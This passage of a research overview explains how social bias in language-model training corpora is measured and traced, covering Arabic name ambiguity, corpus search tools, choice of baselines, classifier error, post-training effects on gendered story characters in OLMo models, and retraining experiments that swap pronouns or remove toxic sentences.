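| Women's names | 63.4% / 77.4% | 99.9% / 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% / 79.0% | 92.8% / 96.0% |
| Dishes | 84.1% / 84.7% | 95.8% / 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% / 78.2% | 99.1% / 97.7% |

In Arabic, the model had much more trouble with Arab places and women's names than with Western ones, though it did better with Arab drinks. In English, most of the gaps were small.

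Accuracy was generally highest for names that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times. Models did poorly with some of the rarest names, but accuracy also dropped for names that appeared more than a million times. Many of the most frequent Arabic names are also ordinary words. For example, the word for the dish makloube also means "flipped". On common Arab place names with a second meaning, models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy, compared with nearly 90% for most models on place names without one. Western names seldom have this problem in Arabic because they are usually spelled by sound.

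Other languages that use the Arabic script add to the difficulty. For instance, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is also a Persian word for "weight". Models did worst with names that they read as a single token. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies have more of these names and performed worse on them.

Counting how often a name's spelling appears therefore doesn't measure how often people write about the place or the dish. Adding more Arabic text might not help much, since it would also add uses of the same spellings as ordinary words. Ambiguity is a convincing explanation because the gaps shrink in English versions of the same posts, where the names lose their second meanings. But the models are also better at English in general, and Naous and Xu did not retrain a model to separate the two effects.

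### Corpora that are secret or too large to read

The developers of most leading models do not publish their training text, so researchers have to use a substitute. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, could not obtain even the original training text for BERT, a model from 2018. They approximated it with a copy of Wikipedia and a newer collection of online books. A substitute may contain biases that the original text lacks, or miss some that it has.

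A few developers release their training data along with their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, does this for its OLMo models. The corpus for the first OLMo, called Dolma, has three trillion tokens, so researchers need special tools to search it. WIMBD finds the documents that contain given words, and infini-gram counts how often a phrase appears.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used WIMBD to look up 220 occupations in Dolma, sampled 100,000 documents for each, and counted gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

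Such a search is fast, but it matches words without analyzing what the sentence means. It counts "The nurse told him to rest" as a male mention of a nurse, even though "him" refers to someone else. These errors may not even out over many sentences. If most doctors in a corpus are men and most of their patients are women, the count will overstate the share of female doctors.

### Choosing a baseline

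Suppose women are 20% of the engineers in a corpus. Whether this is a bias, and in which direction, depends on the baseline. The table uses invented figures for the share of engineers who are women.

| Baseline | Expected share | Difference | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of the population | 50% | −30 points | 0.40 |
| Engineers working today | 15% | +5 points | 1.33 |
| Engineers of the past century | 5% | +15 points | 4.00 |

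Depending on the baseline, the same text underrepresents women by 30 points or overrepresents them by 5 or 15. All three results are valid. A developer who doesn't want a model to suggest that engineers are men would use the first baseline, and one who wants it to describe today's workforce accurately would use the second. The third suits a corpus that is largely about history.

The choice of baseline also affects published results. Thaler and colleagues used one measure of distance from an equal gender split, which runs from 0 to 0.5. Construction jobs scored 0.37, or about 13% female mentions, and healthcare support jobs scored 0.01. By this measure, Dolma has almost no bias in healthcare support. But women do most of that work in the United States, so an equal split in the text underrepresents them. Compared with US labour statistics, Dolma underrepresented women overall.

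US labour statistics are the usual baseline in this research, partly because they are detailed and free. They are a poor standard for a Hindi corpus, or for an English corpus with a lot of text about Nigeria. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) uses the figures as a reference point, not as a target for models. If a study publishes the raw shares, readers can compare them with a different baseline.

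### What the counts leave out

Counting feminine words, like using the word lists for rankings, misses how the text describes people. For example, "My mother was a nurse" and "My mother was only a nurse" each add one to the feminine count. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses one program to find mentions of demographic groups in Common Crawl and a second to classify how favourably the text describes each group.

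This comes closer to measuring prejudice, but each program makes mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right in only 81% of cases.

Errors can also shift the total in one direction. Gadhia and colleagues used a language model to identify the gender of the main character in short stories. They tested it on 9,600 stories whose main character's gender they had specified. It was right for 90.5%, assigned the opposite gender for 5.5% and found no gender in the rest. If it made errors at the same rate for men and women in a corpus where 20% of the people are women, it would mislabel more men as women than women as men, because there are more men. The measured female share would be 23.4%. That 3.4-point error is about two-thirds of the five-point difference in the engineering example.

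Race is harder to count than gender. Trhlik and colleagues counted keywords for racial groups in their approximation of BERT's corpus. Terms for Black people made up 0.062% of the text, terms for white people 0.067% and terms for Asian people 0.034%. These keywords measure how often race is mentioned. As in Wikipedia's categories, most white people in a text are not labeled as white, so the similar figures for Black and white people don't mean that the corpus has nearly as much about one group as the other.

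The categories also differ between countries. "Asian" usually refers to people of Indian or Pakistani descent in Britain, and often to people of Chinese or Korean descent in the United States. Researchers studying Hindi text would need to consider caste, which these keywords leave out. No count of racial groups appears to cover nearly as many languages as Gender-GAP, which covers 55.

A corpus can also mention a group often but contain little of that group's own writing. *Data Caricatures* (2025) studies this problem in the representation of African American Language in pretraining corpora.

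### Why a skewed count does not predict the output

Even a perfect count would not show how biased a model's answers will be, partly because the model may not have been trained on the text in the form researchers counted. Muller and colleagues counted words in raw Common Crawl pages, but developers usually filter such pages before training and may repeat sources they consider reliable. Suppose a developer has 90 million words of web pages, where women are 40% of the people mentioned, and 10 million words of encyclopedia articles, where they are 20%. If both sources mention people at the same rate per word, women are 38% of the total. Including the encyclopedia five times lowers this to 33% without adding any new text.

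Later training can change the output much more. Gadhia and colleagues studied four versions of OLMo 3 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example conversations, one further trained on preferred answers, and a final version trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version wrote stories about people in 15 occupations without being told their gender. The odds that the main character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times in the final version. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise the share of women from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to 26%.

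The fine-tuning data doesn't explain this. It had only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of its mentions of the 15 occupations were male, so a prediction based on the occupation counts would have been in the wrong direction. Part of the first jump may come from the prompts, because the base model continued an unfinished description while the later versions followed an instruction. But the odds kept rising across the three later versions, which all had the same prompt, although the margins of error overlap.

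The stereotypes remained, with secretaries still the most likely to be women and carpenters the least. Thaler and colleagues found much the same in the first OLMo. Its base model mentioned women slightly less often than its training data did, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap but left the stereotypes in place. Counts from the pretraining text may therefore predict which jobs a model associates with women better than they predict how many women it will mention.

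The result also depends on what the model is asked about. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had the first OLMo complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would eat or wear. They then searched Dolma for documents that linked each item to the culture, counting only those that mentioned the two close together and focused mainly on that culture. By this test, the model had memorised the link for 46% of the foods but only 26% of the clothes.

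Many of the other items, such as T-shirts, were so common in the corpus that the model suggested them for most cultures. Some belonged to another culture, as when the model described a Korean neighbour as wearing a Japanese kimono. Counting the documents about Korean clothing would not have predicted that answer.

Finally, the method used to select a model's words can hide a minority altogether. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that common settings discard improbable words. If a model gives "he" a probability of 70%, "they" 22% and "she" 8%, a program that keeps only the most probable words, stopping once their total reaches 90%, will never write "she". But when Thaler and colleagues tried four settings, including this one, the choice of setting made little difference to the first OLMo's base model.

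### Retraining on altered text

Researchers can show that a feature of the text causes a bias by changing that feature, training the model again and comparing the result with a model trained on the original text. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by repeating only part of a training run. The researchers pick test questions on which the model shows the behaviour, find the training documents that might be responsible, alter them and repeat that part of the training. The method requires saved copies of the model from different points in training and the exact training text in its original order, so it works only with fully open models.

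Nadkarni and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in two OLMo 2 models, with one billion and seven billion parameters. The task was again to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. They chose sentences that the models got right only when the pronoun matched the stereotype. They then found documents that mentioned the professions in those sentences and changed "he" to "she" for mostly male jobs and "she" to "he" for mostly female ones.

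Swapping the pronouns reduced the bias in both models and for both kinds of job, compared with retraining on the original text. The researchers repeated each run three times because even identical runs gave slightly different results. The experiment is good evidence that pronouns near job titles contribute to the bias, but it covered only a short stretch early in training. The effect might fade as the model continues training on ordinary text.

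A related experiment on facts suggests that co-occurrence counts don't fully explain what models learn. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in one stretch of the training data that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half stopped the learning completely, but it changed 17% to 44% of the text. Models evidently learn from documents that don't contain both words, or remember enough from earlier documents. If models learn stereotypes the same way, counts like those of Thaler and colleagues capture only part of the cause.

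For questions without obvious keywords, the researchers used search methods to find the relevant documents. On a set of science questions, replacing the documents ranked highest by BM25, a word-matching method, cut the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%. Replacing those ranked highest by a retriever based on embeddings cut it to 59.4%, so word matching was better at finding the text that the model had learned from.

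Trhlik and colleagues retrained models from scratch. They shortened training by using a BabyLM, a small model that learns from only 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard. One training run takes just over 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

In one experiment, researchers added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the gender swapped. This made the corpus 59% larger, so to control for size, they also trained a model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. The balanced text clearly limited the model's bias, while the random duplicates had only a small effect.

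In another experiment, the researchers deleted the 3.4% of sentences that a classifier had marked as toxic or hateful. Bias fell significantly, and the model's language skills became slightly worse. The weaker language skills could have explained the drop in bias, because models with weaker skills tend to get lower bias scores on these tests. But deleting the same number of harmless sentences weakened the model's language skills as much without reducing bias as much, so toxic text seems to be a cause of bias. Having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences politely reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because Llama introduced biases of its own.

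The bias scores in these experiments are intrinsic, so they may not predict how a search system would behave. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, which researchers would then have to test on larger models.

All these retraining experiments used English. Swapping pronouns would do nothing in Finnish, which has no gendered pronouns, and in Spanish researchers would also have to change articles, adjectives and many nouns. But small models are cheap enough to train that a multilingual experiment is realistic. Researchers could train one model on ordinary English and Finnish text and another on the same Finnish text with gender-balanced English. If the second model showed less bias in Finnish, the difference would have to come from the English text.
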